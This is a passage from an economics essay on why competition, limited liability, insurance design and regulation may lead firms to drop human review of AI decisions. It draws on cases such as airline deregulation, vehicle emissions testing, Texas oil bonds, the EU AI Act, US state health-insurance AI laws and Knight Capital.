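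Most of these measures also cost money, but a more expensive check can be more profitable. Suppose the AI gets 1% of claims wrong and reviewers catch 30% of those errors. A $4 review saves $3 on average, so the insurer loses $1 per claim. If training and a lighter workload raise the cost to $5 and the catch rate to 60%, the review saves $6 and the insurer gains $1. A manager who compared the existing check only with no check would drop the check and miss the better option.

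### Why a firm may not bring a check back

If a firm drops a human check too early, the loss of skills that Mitchell and colleagues describe could make it unprofitable to restore the check once mistakes become expensive. Suppose the insurer drops its check when the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%. Two years later, fraudsters learn how to fool the AI, and the error rate returns to 1%. The original reviewers would have saved the insurer $6 a claim at a cost of $4. But if the remaining staff are out of practice and catch only 30% of errors, a review saves $3 and costs $4. Bringing the check back would lose the insurer money until it retrained its staff or hired better reviewers.

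Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their underlying task without AI, so that someone still understands the work well enough to oversee it. A firm that has dropped its checks would then be paying to maintain skills it may not need for years, while a rival that skips this practice has lower costs. Competition could therefore gradually reduce a firm's ability to restore human review, even if every check it dropped was unprofitable at the time.

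An AI-native firm that never had reviewers would find it even harder to add them, because it would have to hire people who had learned the work elsewhere, probably at incumbents. If incumbents had also stopped training reviewers, there might be few to hire.

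## Whether customers, courts and insurers punish firms that drop human checks

A human check is worth keeping if it costs less than the losses it prevents, but a firm counts only the losses it bears itself. Suppose an insurer's AI gets 1% of claims wrong, its reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and each uncaught error does $1,000 of damage. A $4 review then prevents $6 of harm on average. But if the firm can lose at most $500 of each $1,000, the review is worth at most $3 to the firm, so the firm will drop it.

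Customers can leave, courts can award damages, and insurers can charge higher premiums. Each of these can make a firm bear more of the harm it causes, but how much depends on who suffers the harm and how much money the firm has.

### Why partial liability favours small new firms

A firm of any size can avoid paying for part of the harm it causes if the victims never notice the error or can't prove who caused it. A small firm can also be what economists call judgment-proof, meaning it has too little capital to pay for the harm it may cause.

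Let $D$ be the harm from an uncaught error, $q$ the chance that someone makes the firm pay, and $V$ the most its owners can lose. The firm will keep a check that costs $c$ if

$$c < p \times d \times q \times \min(D, V)$$

where $p$ is the AI's error rate and $d$ is the share of errors the reviewer catches. If errors vary in size, the last term is an average over all of them.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 99 of every 100 errors cost $100 each and the other costs $90,100. Suppose also that two firms handle the same kind of claim with the same AI, and that victims always sue.

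| | Established firm | New firm |
|---|---|---|
| Most its owners can lose | $10 million | $10,000 |
| Average loss to the firm from an uncaught error | $1,000 | $199 |
| Value of a review to the firm | $6.00 | $1.19 |
| Does it pay for the $4 review? | Yes | No |
| Cost of reviews and errors to the firm, per claim | $8.00 | $1.99 |
| Cost of reviews and errors to everyone, per claim | $8.00 | $10.00 |

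The new firm can charge $6 less per claim than its rival, even though it does $2 more damage per claim than it saves. Its lower price might well help it grow faster. The review is worth its cost to a firm's owners only if they have at least about $57,000 to lose.

New firms can also escape liability by closing before an error is discovered. Suppose an error takes ten years to come to light. A firm with a 10% chance of closing each year has a 35% chance of still existing to pay for it, so a $1,000 harm costs the firm $349 on average, and the review is worth about $2.10 to it. For a firm with a 2% chance of closing each year, the review is worth $4.90, which is enough to keep it.

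However, the owners can lose much more than the firm's bank balance, because they also lose its future profits if it fails. A start-up that investors value at $50 million has good reason to be careful. Licensed insurers must also hold capital, so the example fits a contractor that handles claims for others better than it fits an insurer.

### How much checking a given liability buys

Catalini and colleagues include a firm's spending on checks in their model of AI and verification. The firm uses an amount $L_a$ of AI labour, and a share $1-\tau$ of the output goes against what people intended. With a budget of $B$ for each check, the firm can verify a share $s_v(B)$ of the output, at a total cost of $\mathcal{C}(B)$. Each unit of bad output that it fails to verify costs the firm $\ell$, which they call the priced liability wedge. The firm chooses $B$ to minimize

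$$\mathcal{C}(B) + \ell\,(1-\tau)\,(1-s_v(B))\,L_a$$

A firm should keep raising its budget for checks until the next dollar spent saves only a dollar of liability. The best budget rises with liability and with the amount of AI work, and falls as the AI becomes more reliable. As liability approaches zero, checks save the firm almost nothing, so spending on them falls towards the lowest feasible level.

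The shape of the collapse depends on how quickly extra checking becomes less productive, and the model has no fixed rate for this. Suppose, for example, that a firm's AI makes a million decisions a year, 1% of them are harmful, and each harmful decision does $1,000 of damage unless the firm verifies it. Suppose also that each extra $1 million spent on checks cuts the unverified share of decisions by about 63%.

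| Liability for each unverified harmful decision | Spending on checks | Share of decisions verified | Harm left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2.3 million | 90% | $1 million |
| $500 | $1.6 million | 80% | $2 million |
| $200 | $0.7 million | 50% | $5 million |
| $100 or less | None | 0% | $10 million |

Halving the firm's liability reduces its spending on checks by only 30% but doubles the harm. Once its share of the loss falls to a tenth, the firm stops checking altogether, because even the first dollar spent on checks would save it no more than a dollar.

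In the same example, a better AI would reduce spending on checks but not the harm. If only 0.1% of decisions were harmful, a firm that bore the full loss would stop checking, and the harm would stay at $1 million.

Catalini and colleagues add that firms would check AI's work too little even if they paid for most of their own failures, because part of the benefit of checking goes to others. When a firm develops a good way to verify AI's work, its rivals can use the resulting tools and knowledge.

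This calculation leaves out the revenue that checking brings in. In the full model, a firm's sales depend on how much of its output it checks, so a firm with no legal liability might still check if its customers cared enough.

### Passengers and airline safety

Customers have most reason to punish carelessness when it hurts them. Airlines are a useful test because passengers care a lot about safety but can't inspect an airline's maintenance before they book. The United States began to deregulate its airlines in 1978, which let in new carriers and allowed competition on price. Critics expected airlines to skimp on safety.

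Flying still became safer after airlines were deregulated. The accident rate per flight was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before (Rose 1991, *Fear of Flying?*). Rose also reviews a study of 42 jet engines, which found that airlines waited longer between maintenance visits after deregulation but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Some of the earlier maintenance may have been unnecessary, and some human checks on AI may be too.

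The safety record of the new airlines is mixed. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, calculated that passengers on new jet carriers were twelve times as likely to die per flight as those on the established trunk airlines between 1979 and 1986. But only 3 of the 19 entrants had any passenger deaths, each in a single accident. Most studies of all accidents, which are more common than fatal ones and so give steadier figures, found that entrants were no worse. One estimated that entrants had roughly half the accident rate of established airlines, other things being equal, and suggested that regulators watched entrants more closely.

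*Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) compared two groups of airlines between 1991 and 1995 and found that the later entrants did somewhat worse on total accidents.

| Rate per 100,000 departures, 1991–1995 | New jet airlines | Established jet airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and incidents | 7.59 | 5.05 |
| Near mid-air collisions | 1.70 | 0.99 |
| Pilot deviations (breaches of flight rules) | 1.48 | 2.46 |

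The new airlines made only 145,000 departures a year, compared with 5.8 million by the established ones, and Savage estimates that their worse record caused about 1.3 extra deaths a year. Careless entrants have little effect on an industry's average safety record while they are small. The new airlines' record may also reflect inexperience more than carelessness, since Rose found that airlines with more operating experience had fewer fatal accidents.

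Airlines lose money after crashes, but passengers soon return. In one study that Rose reviews, an airline's share price fell by about 1.5% in the two days after a fatal accident, or roughly $12 million in 1990 dollars. Another found a fall of 2.3% when the pilot was at fault, and attributed a third to a half of the loss to higher insurance premiums. Accidents had virtually no effect on demand before deregulation. After deregulation, an airline that had an accident lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, though this estimate comes from only 13 accidents and is very imprecise.

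Airlines with less to lose also seem to take less care. Savage cites theoretical work showing that a firm near bankruptcy may choose a low level of safety because its shareholders won't bear the cost of a crash. In Rose's data, an operating margin 5 percentage points higher was associated with a fatal accident rate more than 15% lower the following year. The link was strongest among small and medium-sized airlines. Savage notes that three quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation, when richer airlines may simply have bought safer jets sooner.

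An AI-run firm's errors will usually be much harder to notice than a plane crash. A policyholder whose insurer underpays a claim by $300 may never find out, and a hundred thousand such errors would not make the news. If passengers forget a crash within months, customers probably won't reliably punish a firm for errors they don't notice.

Savage also estimates that airline deregulation caused 9 to 12 additional aviation deaths a year but saved 200 to 300 lives because people flew instead of driving. An AI-run firm that makes more mistakes than its established rivals could likewise do good if its low prices let it serve people who would otherwise have had something worse. For example, someone who can't afford a lawyer might be better off with a contract that no human has checked than with no contract.

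### Customers who want a lenient check

In some markets, customers reward a firm for checking badly. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the pollution from a faulty car mostly harms other people. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages can't compete by charging less.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars fail, that increase means about one in every 100 cars that should fail passes instead. Garages had a reason to be lenient, because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

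Two comparisons suggest that garages in crowded areas passed more cars because competition made them more lenient. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles did not become more lenient when more garages operated nearby. The effect also appeared in cars from 2000 or earlier, whose test was easier to fake, but hardly at all in newer cars.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that new garages lead a "race to the bottom", but their figures support this only for the most crowded places. In a garage's first year, its pass rate was about 0.29 points higher for each nearby rival, compared with 0.07 for established garages. With no rivals nearby, however, a new garage's pass rate was almost a full point lower than an established one's. A new garage would pass more cars than an established one only if it had at least five rivals nearby, and about 6% of garages did. With the average number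 of rivals, 1.6, its pass rate was about 0.6 points lower. Entry was not an easy way to make money either, since almost three quarters of new garages stopped testing within two years.

Competition had a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each local market. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a new competitor entered, the share of cars that passed at established companies rose by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions test alone, it rose from 90% to about 95%, so companies rejected about half as many polluting cars. Local air pollution rose by about 20%.

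Most of this change came with the first rival. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, they found almost no effect. The effect in New York may therefore be small because its garages were already lenient, not because competition is harmless.

Established companies in Chile also became more lenient at least two quarters before the newcomer opened. Barahona and colleagues suggest that the companies wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time drivers had a choice. Igami found similar pre-emption among disk-drive makers.

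The Chilean inspections also cover brakes and other safety equipment. Companies became more lenient on these too, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in road accidents. Drivers may learn about a fault even if the car passes, and then repair it or drive more carefully because they could be hurt. They don't have the same reason to fix a faulty exhaust. Accidents have many other causes, though, so the researchers could have missed a small increase.

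For some of the decisions that firms hand to AI, the customer wants a pass, as a driver does at an emissions test. A company wants a clean report from its auditor, and an advertiser wants its advertisement approved. If an AI approves more readily than a sceptical employee, the firm that removes the employee gains customers, and investors or viewers suffer the consequences. Someone who pays for a tax return or medical advice wants the right answer, so a firm that drops its checks risks losing that customer if the customer can tell when the answer is wrong.

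Removing human judgment can also make a check stricter. New York's garages use a computerized test that leaves inspectors less discretion than the older tailpipe test. Bennett and colleagues report that people in the field consider it harder to manipulate. An AI that approves advertisements might resist pressure from a large client better than an employee who fears losing the account. That would depend on whether the firm could adjust the AI to please the client.

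### What courts can collect

People who aren't a firm's customers can't take their business elsewhere when it harms them, but they may be able to sue. In principle, this corrects the problem with emissions tests, because a court can make a firm pay for harm to strangers as well as to customers, though it can't collect more money than the firm has.

Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer, said in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026) that by the time a bankruptcy court considers the costs of oilfield pollution, there often isn't much money left. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes Remnant, a company that arrived in the New Mexico oilfields in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years. Its leaders moved assets and liabilities between companies they managed. Remnant left 401 wells, many of them idle and possibly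 abandoned.

AI could make it easier to divide a business in this way, because copies of an AI-run company might need little more than registration, while each human-run company needs managers and staff. Byrnes imagines one person founding 100,000 companies that run themselves. If each held only a few thousand dollars, a court could take everything from the one that caused a disaster and the owner would lose very little. Courts sometimes disregard such divisions, but victims would first have to show who was behind the companies.

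A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to insure itself. In the example with the two firms, one claim in 10,000 leads to a $90,100 loss, so full cover would cost at least $9 a claim. Without cover, the new firm expects to lose only about $1 a claim, because it has $10,000 to lose. Its owners would be buying insurance mostly to protect other people. A legislature that wants such firms to carry insurance therefore has to require it.

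### When Texas made oil producers buy cover

A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas producers to obtain a bond, in effect insurance that pays for environmental damage if the producer can't. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the price of each bond on the producer's ability to pay for damage and its safety record. Careless firms with little money therefore faced the biggest increase in costs.

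Boomhower (2019) measured the results in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. From March 2002, the rule applied to each producer when it renewed its annual licence. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so producers couldn't choose when to comply. This let Boomhower compare producers already under the rule with similar ones that were not.

The rule raised the share of producers leaving the industry that year by about 5 percentage points, from roughly 10%. The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* breaks this down by producer size, with each year running from March to February.

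| Size of producer | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

More than a quarter of the smallest producers left in a single year, while the largest were unaffected. Small producers that stayed cut their output by about 5%. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

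Environmental damage fell too. Small producers leaving the industry abandoned about 0.03 unplugged wells for each lease they operated, down from about 0.09. In total, departing firms went from abandoning about 16 wells a month to 3. Violations of environmental rules fell by about 23%. The American Economic Association notes that the improvement came from small drillers, partly because those with the worst records left.

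The rule helped careful producers compete. Before the rule, careless producers could stay in business by leaving some of their costs to others. Once they had to pay those costs in advance, many closed within a year, far faster than markets usually shift business towards productive firms. But most of the firms that left were tiny. The smallest fifth of producers each earned less than about $27,000 a year, so their departure moved little of the industry's output.

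A similar rule for AI-run firms could remove the advantage that comes from having little to lose. But insurers would find an AI system harder to judge than an abandoned well, which stays in place and which an inspector can count. The AI system has no history of large failures and may change with its next update. The cover must also be large enough, because a firm with little capital can't pay for harm beyond the limit of its bond.

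### When insurance would reward a human check

Insurance makes a firm keep its checks only if the premium depends on them. In the earlier case where every error costs $1,000, an insurer that covers all the losses must charge at least $10 a claim if nobody reviews the AI's decisions, and $4 if a person does. A firm that pays $4 for the review saves $6 on its premium, so it keeps the review even if it has no capital of its own.

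Badly designed insurance could reduce human oversight. If the insurer can't tell which firms review claims, it has to charge them all the same premium. A firm that reviewed its claims would then spend $4 on the reviews and save nothing on its premium. Even a rich firm that had kept its checks while uninsured would drop them, and premiums would rise to $10 for everyone.

Insurers can limit this problem by making the firm pay part of each loss. In this example, the review would be worth its cost only if the firm bore at least $667 of every $1,000 lost. A firm with few assets might be unable to pay that share, so the insurer would need to inspect the firm's human checks or demand a deposit. Insurers can also raise premiums after a loss. Airlines whose pilots caused a fatal crash paid extra liability premiums over the next five years totaling about 90% of one year's premium. Raising premiums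 works poorly for rare errors, because a small firm may operate for years before its first serious loss and close soon after it.

Where firms do have to pay for failures, Catalini and colleagues expect them to compete on how much risk they can bear. A firm would sell a guaranteed result instead of just the AI's work, and compensate the customer if the result was wrong. To do this profitably, it would need capital to cover losses and good data for checking the AI's output. They predict that a few large firms would employ the best human experts and dominate the market for high-assurance work, while other firms sold cheaper work without a guarantee.

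Weak liability gives new firms an advantage, and strong liability would then give established firms an equally clear one. A new firm with little capital could still compete by buying insurance, but the insurer would want evidence of how often the firm's AI goes wrong. An established firm with a long record of claims can supply that evidence far more easily.

Insurers care about the size of losses and may not care whether a person or a machine prevents them. If an AI reviewer catches 70% of errors for a few cents, an insurer could offer nearly the same discount for it as for a good human reviewer. Liability would then lead firms to keep checking decisions, but human oversight would continue to fall.

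Catalini and colleagues warn against relying on AI to verify AI, because the two may share blind spots. A firm would then record more verified decisions while catching fewer of the errors that matter. For an insurer, the greater danger is that many clients using the same models could fail in the same way at once. Insurers can pay large claims because most clients have no loss in a given year. An insurer worried about a shared failure would have a reason to pay for human review even if human reviewers caught fewer errors than a machine in an ordinary year.

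## What regulation can do to keep human oversight in place

A firm that has to pay for its AI's errors will look for the cheapest way to prevent them, and that may be a second AI. A government that wants people to keep reviewing decisions therefore has to require human review or make decisions that no person has reviewed more expensive. The rule's effect depends heavily on which firms it covers, because a rule that doesn't cover new firms helps them grow.

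### How a rule changes an entrant's cost advantage

Suppose a human check costs $4 a decision. If the law requires the check only of incumbents, entrants have a $4 advantage on each decision, and incumbents can't legally remove it by skipping the check too. If the law requires the check of every firm, and firms obey, the advantage disappears.

Whether firms obey a rule requiring human checks depends on the fine. A firm that skips 100 checks saves $400. If the regulator catches 1% of breaches, the firm pays one fine on average, so the fine for each missing check must exceed $400 to deter it. If the regulator caught 10%, a fine of just over $40 would be enough.

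A firm that has dropped all its human checks is easier to catch, since one inspection can reveal the whole practice. But if a regulator inspects 5% of firms a year and a firm saves $400,000 a year by skipping checks, the fine would have to exceed $8 million to make skipping them unprofitable on average. Few start-ups could pay that much, which is one reason to require a bond or insurance in advance.

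The table shows how much less the entrant spends per decision than the incumbent under several rules. A minus sign means the entrant spends more. The incumbent makes a million decisions a year and reviews them all, while the entrant reviews its decisions only if the rule requires it.

| Rule | Entrant makes 10,000 decisions a year | Entrant makes 1 million decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only incumbents must review | $4.00 | $4.00 |
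| Every firm must review | $0 | $0 |
| Every firm must review and do paperwork costing $100,000 a year | −$9.90 | $0 |
| Entrants need a licence that requires review and costs $100,000 a year, and incumbents already have one | −$10.00 | −$0.10 |
| Every firm must employ a human director for $50,000 a year | −$0.95 | $4.00 |
| Every firm pays a $3 tax on each unreviewed decision | $1.00 | $1.00 |

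Paperwork and licences are a heavy burden for small entrants but barely affect large ones. A rule requiring a human director also makes it harder to start a firm, but it doesn't lead people to review any more decisions, and an entrant that survives and grows regains its $4 advantage.

A tax of any size reduces the advantage of skipping review, and once it exceeds $4 the entrant does better to review. But the tax must apply only to *unreviewed* decisions. The tax on automated tasks that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour would cost a firm the same whether or not a person approved everything the AI did.

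### The European rules that start in 2027 and 2028

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants, score borrowers and price life or health insurance. The high-risk category does not include systems that settle private insurance claims, so Lemonade or Allianz could automate pet and spoiled-food claims without triggering these duties.

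Two of the act's articles deal with human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, monitor them, override or reverse any of their outputs, and halt them with a stop button or something similar. The Commission's *Article 26* requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The firms must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to pose a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Article 26 has no exemption for small firms.

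Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where at least two people must confirm a match before the firm acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt from this requirement. An insurer whose two supervisors opened 5% of cases and could overturn any of them might well comply. The articles therefore protect the ability to intervene but largely let the firm choose its level of oversight.

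These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

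Progress since then has been slow. By October 2026, after missing two deadlines, Europe's standards bodies had published one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) adds that a country can enforce the parts already in force only once it has set up an authority to do so. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has merely bought itself time.

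The Omnibus left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but eased other duties for smaller firms. Small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger ones, may submit simplified technical documents and scale their quality management to their size. This is a sensible way to help entrants because it cuts the fixed cost of complying without removing any human check.

The lower limits on fines are harder to defend. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm and whichever is lower for a small one. The Omnibus also applies the lower limit to the somewhat larger firms. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million that skips 100,000 required checks a year at €4 each saves €400,000, while its largest possible fine is €60,000. The fine would not deter it even if the authority were certain to catch it every year. The authority could also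 order it to correct the system or stop using it, and for small firms that threat probably matters more than the fine.

Another provision could favour incumbents by exempting high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start, until their design changes significantly. A bank could keep using a 2026 lending system without complying, while a start-up that launched its own in 2028 would have to comply from the first day. The start-up could also be exempt if it bought the older system, since the exemption covers further copies of the same type and model. But firms that rely on the exemption have to forgo major improvements, and AI has been improving so quickly that few are likely to accept that for long.

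### American states and the refusal of health cover

American states have gone further than the EU on prior authorization, where a health insurer must agree to pay for a treatment a doctor has recommended before it goes ahead. As of April 2026, nine states had laws on the use of AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights. Others followed later that year. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that the new laws require human oversight when an insurer decides against a patient.

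PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* describes Washington's law as perhaps the most comprehensive of the new state laws. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* covers the laws in Georgia and Illinois.

| State law | What a person must review | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, SB 5395 | Every refusal of prior authorization on grounds of medical necessity | 11 June 2026 |
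| Georgia, SB 444 | Every decision against the patient | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 3114 | Every decision to pay a claim as a cheaper service than the one billed | 1 January 2028 |

Unlike the European articles, these laws create a human checkpoint, but only for decisions that hurt the patient or the doctor. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests and its AI recommends refusing 100 of them. A doctor must review those 100, but the AI can approve the other 900 alone, so the law guarantees human review of only 10% of the requests. The law also changes what the insurer refuses. If a doctor's review costs $40, the insurer loses money by contesting a $30 test, so it will approve the test. The required reviews cover refusals, which the insurer has the least reason to check voluntarily. It already has a financial reason to check approvals, because it loses money on payments it shouldn't make.

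The laws mostly preserve what insurers already do. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* cites a national survey in which roughly three in four health plans used AI to approve requests, while about 8% to 12% used it to support refusals. The laws may affect new firms more, because a new insurer in Washington can't start out with automated refusals.

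The main gap in state regulation is self-insured health plans, in which employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance. Many American employers have such plans, and federal law usually shields them from state insurance rules, according to Becker's *Federal vs. state AI rules*. About 90 million people have state-regulated cover, while 156 million have cover through an employer, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results*. The second figure overstates the gap, because states do regulate the insurance that some employers buy. But an employer can avoid state rules by becoming self-insured, so business could shift to plans with fewer human checks without any new firm entering the market. InsuranceNewsNet also notes that large insurers can easily afford state fines.

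The federal government may try to overturn some state AI laws. An executive order directs the Department of Justice to challenge those that conflict with federal policy, although Congress had declined to limit the states' powers. An order can't repeal a state law, so the outcome depends on the courts or new legislation. According to Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, there was still no comprehensive federal framework for medical AI in November 2026, and 22 states had passed 33 laws on AI in health care by the end of July.

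### Mortgage lenders outside the banking rules

The American mortgage market shows how much business can move to firms that new rules do not cover. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tightened the rules for banks, but many of the new rules did not apply to shadow banks, which lend money without taking deposits. Shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Lighter regulation could explain this growth, but so could better technology, because some shadow banks were "fintech" lenders that handled applications almost entirely online.

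In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) estimated how much regulation and technology each contributed to the growth of shadow banks. They looked at four burdens on banks: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the rights to collect loan payments, lawsuits over past mortgages, and a change of supervisor for some lenders. These burdens were heavier in some places than in others, depending on which banks operated there. Where they were heavier, banks lent less and shadow banks filled part of the gap. Their model of the market attributes about 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology.

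Fintech lenders grew while charging 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest than other shadow banks, or about $300 a year on a $200,000 loan. Borrowers apparently accepted the higher rate because they valued the convenience. A new firm that avoids a costly rule can therefore gain business without passing the savings on to its customers, because its regulated rivals cut back.

The 60% figure doesn't carry over directly to human oversight, because capital rules and lawsuits can make a bank give up a whole line of business, while a $4 human check probably wouldn't. But the case shows that a gap in regulation can contribute more to entrants' growth than their technology does. If regulators required human review at banks and insurers but not at software companies making the same decisions for them, they could speed up the shift they wanted to prevent.

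The government did have other ways to reach shadow banks. These lenders sold most of their loans, often with guarantees from government-backed bodies, which could have attached conditions to the guarantees. AI-run firms also depend on other businesses, such as banks, payment companies and the suppliers of their AI models. A regulator that can't inspect thousands of small firms could set conditions for the few large businesses that serve them.

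### Apps that disappeared under Europe's data protection law

Regulation that covers every firm can also drive out existing products and discourage new ones. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies to firms of any size that handle Europeans' personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

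"GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" uses a model of the app market to estimate that, in the long run, the EU's privacy law reduces both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third. Most apps fail, and developers can't tell in advance which will succeed, so when they launch fewer apps, some successes are lost too. The estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, so it doesn't show whether the law was worthwhile.

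A similar fall in entry would slow the loss of human oversight through selection. In the earlier example, new firms lowered an industry's oversight level by 0.7 points a year. Half as many new firms would lower it by 0.35 points a year. Incumbents could still cut their own checks as fast as the law allowed, and they would face fewer new rivals.

Apps are probably an extreme case. A developer can launch one for very little, so even a modest legal cost is large by comparison. A new insurer already has to pay for a licence, capital and actuaries, so a duty to review some decisions would add proportionately less to its costs. An oversight rule is likely to affect entry most in businesses that are otherwise cheap to start, such as bookkeeping or online advice.

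### Automated limits in stock trading

In stock trading, American regulators accepted that people could not approve each decision and required automated limits instead. Traders reach an exchange through a broker, but before 2010 some brokers let high-speed trading firms send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's name, without checking them first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with its Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010.

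Under the rule, a broker's systems must block orders that exceed preset limits on credit or capital, or that look like mistakes. The broker must control these limits itself, review them regularly, and have its chief executive certify each year that the limits comply with the rule. No person has to approve an order, so the oversight level can be close to zero. The rule makes a named person responsible for the limits, and it covers new trading firms automatically, because they can reach the exchange only through a broker or by becoming one.

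On 1 August 2012, the opening of the market triggered old code that a technician had mistakenly left on one of the broker Knight Capital's eight order-handling servers. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million and had to find a rescuer within days.

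No employee could have approved 1,500 trades a second, but people could have stopped the trading sooner. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them because the firm did not treat such messages as alerts. Once trading began, Knight had the equivalent of the stop button that Article 14 will require, but its staff struggled to find the cause and didn't know what to stop.

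The SEC found that Knight had lacked adequate limits and that its chief executive's certification was deficient. It fined the firm $12 million, less than 3% of what the error had already cost. Knight's owners bore nearly all of the loss, so they had excellent reason to be careful, yet the controls still failed. Making a firm pay for its mistakes doesn't help much if its managers don't know that a mistake is possible. A rule that specifies the limits can help in that case, if someone checks that they work before anything goes wrong.

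### Licences that start with full review

Licensing lets a regulator check a firm's controls before the firm has customers. Utah is testing, in phases, an AI from the company Doctronic that helps patients renew existing prescriptions. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner has to authorize every renewal. Doctronic therefore starts with a human check on every renewal, whereas the argument about competition assumes that new firms start with few checks. The state would have to allow any later reduction in Doctronic's checks.

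Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may need something like the licences that doctors and lawyers hold. Agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure might need special training, or might be allowed to transact only on approved platforms, where others could monitor them.

The evidence a regulator demands will affect large and small firms differently. Suppose the regulator will relax human review once a firm has handled 3,000 reviewed cases without an error. This is a reasonable test, because an AI that made an error once in every 1,000 cases would have only a 5% chance of passing. At $4 a review, the test costs $12,000, which most start-ups can afford. But an incumbent with 10,000 cases a day could finish within a day, while a start-up with ten cases a day would need 300 days. The regulator could reduce this disadvantage by letting applicants test their AI on past cases, or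 by accepting results from other states.

Licences can also protect established firms and professions from competition. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending Doctronic's programme, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. Doctors usually make up most of such boards, and they earn money from appointments that AI could replace. The board's objection may still be right. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, considers renewals a fairly low-risk use but told Tanner that a patient's latest blood tests might call for a different dose.

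One safeguard against self-interest would be to set the standard before the trial begins and judge human prescribers by it too. If the AI then made fewer serious errors than the human prescribers, the board would find it hard to justify keeping full review. Regulators don't yet have such a standard. Anderson asks whether an algorithm for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would be good enough with 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy, and says nobody knows.

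### Human directors and their duties

American company law already requires some human involvement. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every director of a corporation must be a natural person, so a corporation can't put an AI on its board. Other states have similar rules.

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* describes a way round this through the limited liability company, a more flexible legal form. A person sets up the company, signs an agreement that it will do whatever a piece of software decides, and then withdraws. A model law for such companies dissolves any that has no members for 90 days in a row, but this provision is not mandatory, so the founder could leave behind a company with no human owner or manager. The same method would be less certain to work with a partnership, which has traditionally needed at least two people.

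Even where directors must be human, the law doesn't tell them how many decisions to review. Courts may expect a large corporation to have a programme to monitor whether it obeys the law. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* gives the example of a tax-preparation company whose AI reads changes to the tax code and updates its own advice. The board might have to decide whether the AI is accurate enough to do this alone or human specialists should check its revisions. Once the AI clearly outperforms the specialists, the directors might do their duty just by making sure the software is up to date, as people don't check a pocket calculator's answers by hand. The article also cites a stricter view, that a board must always keep some power to overrule the AI.

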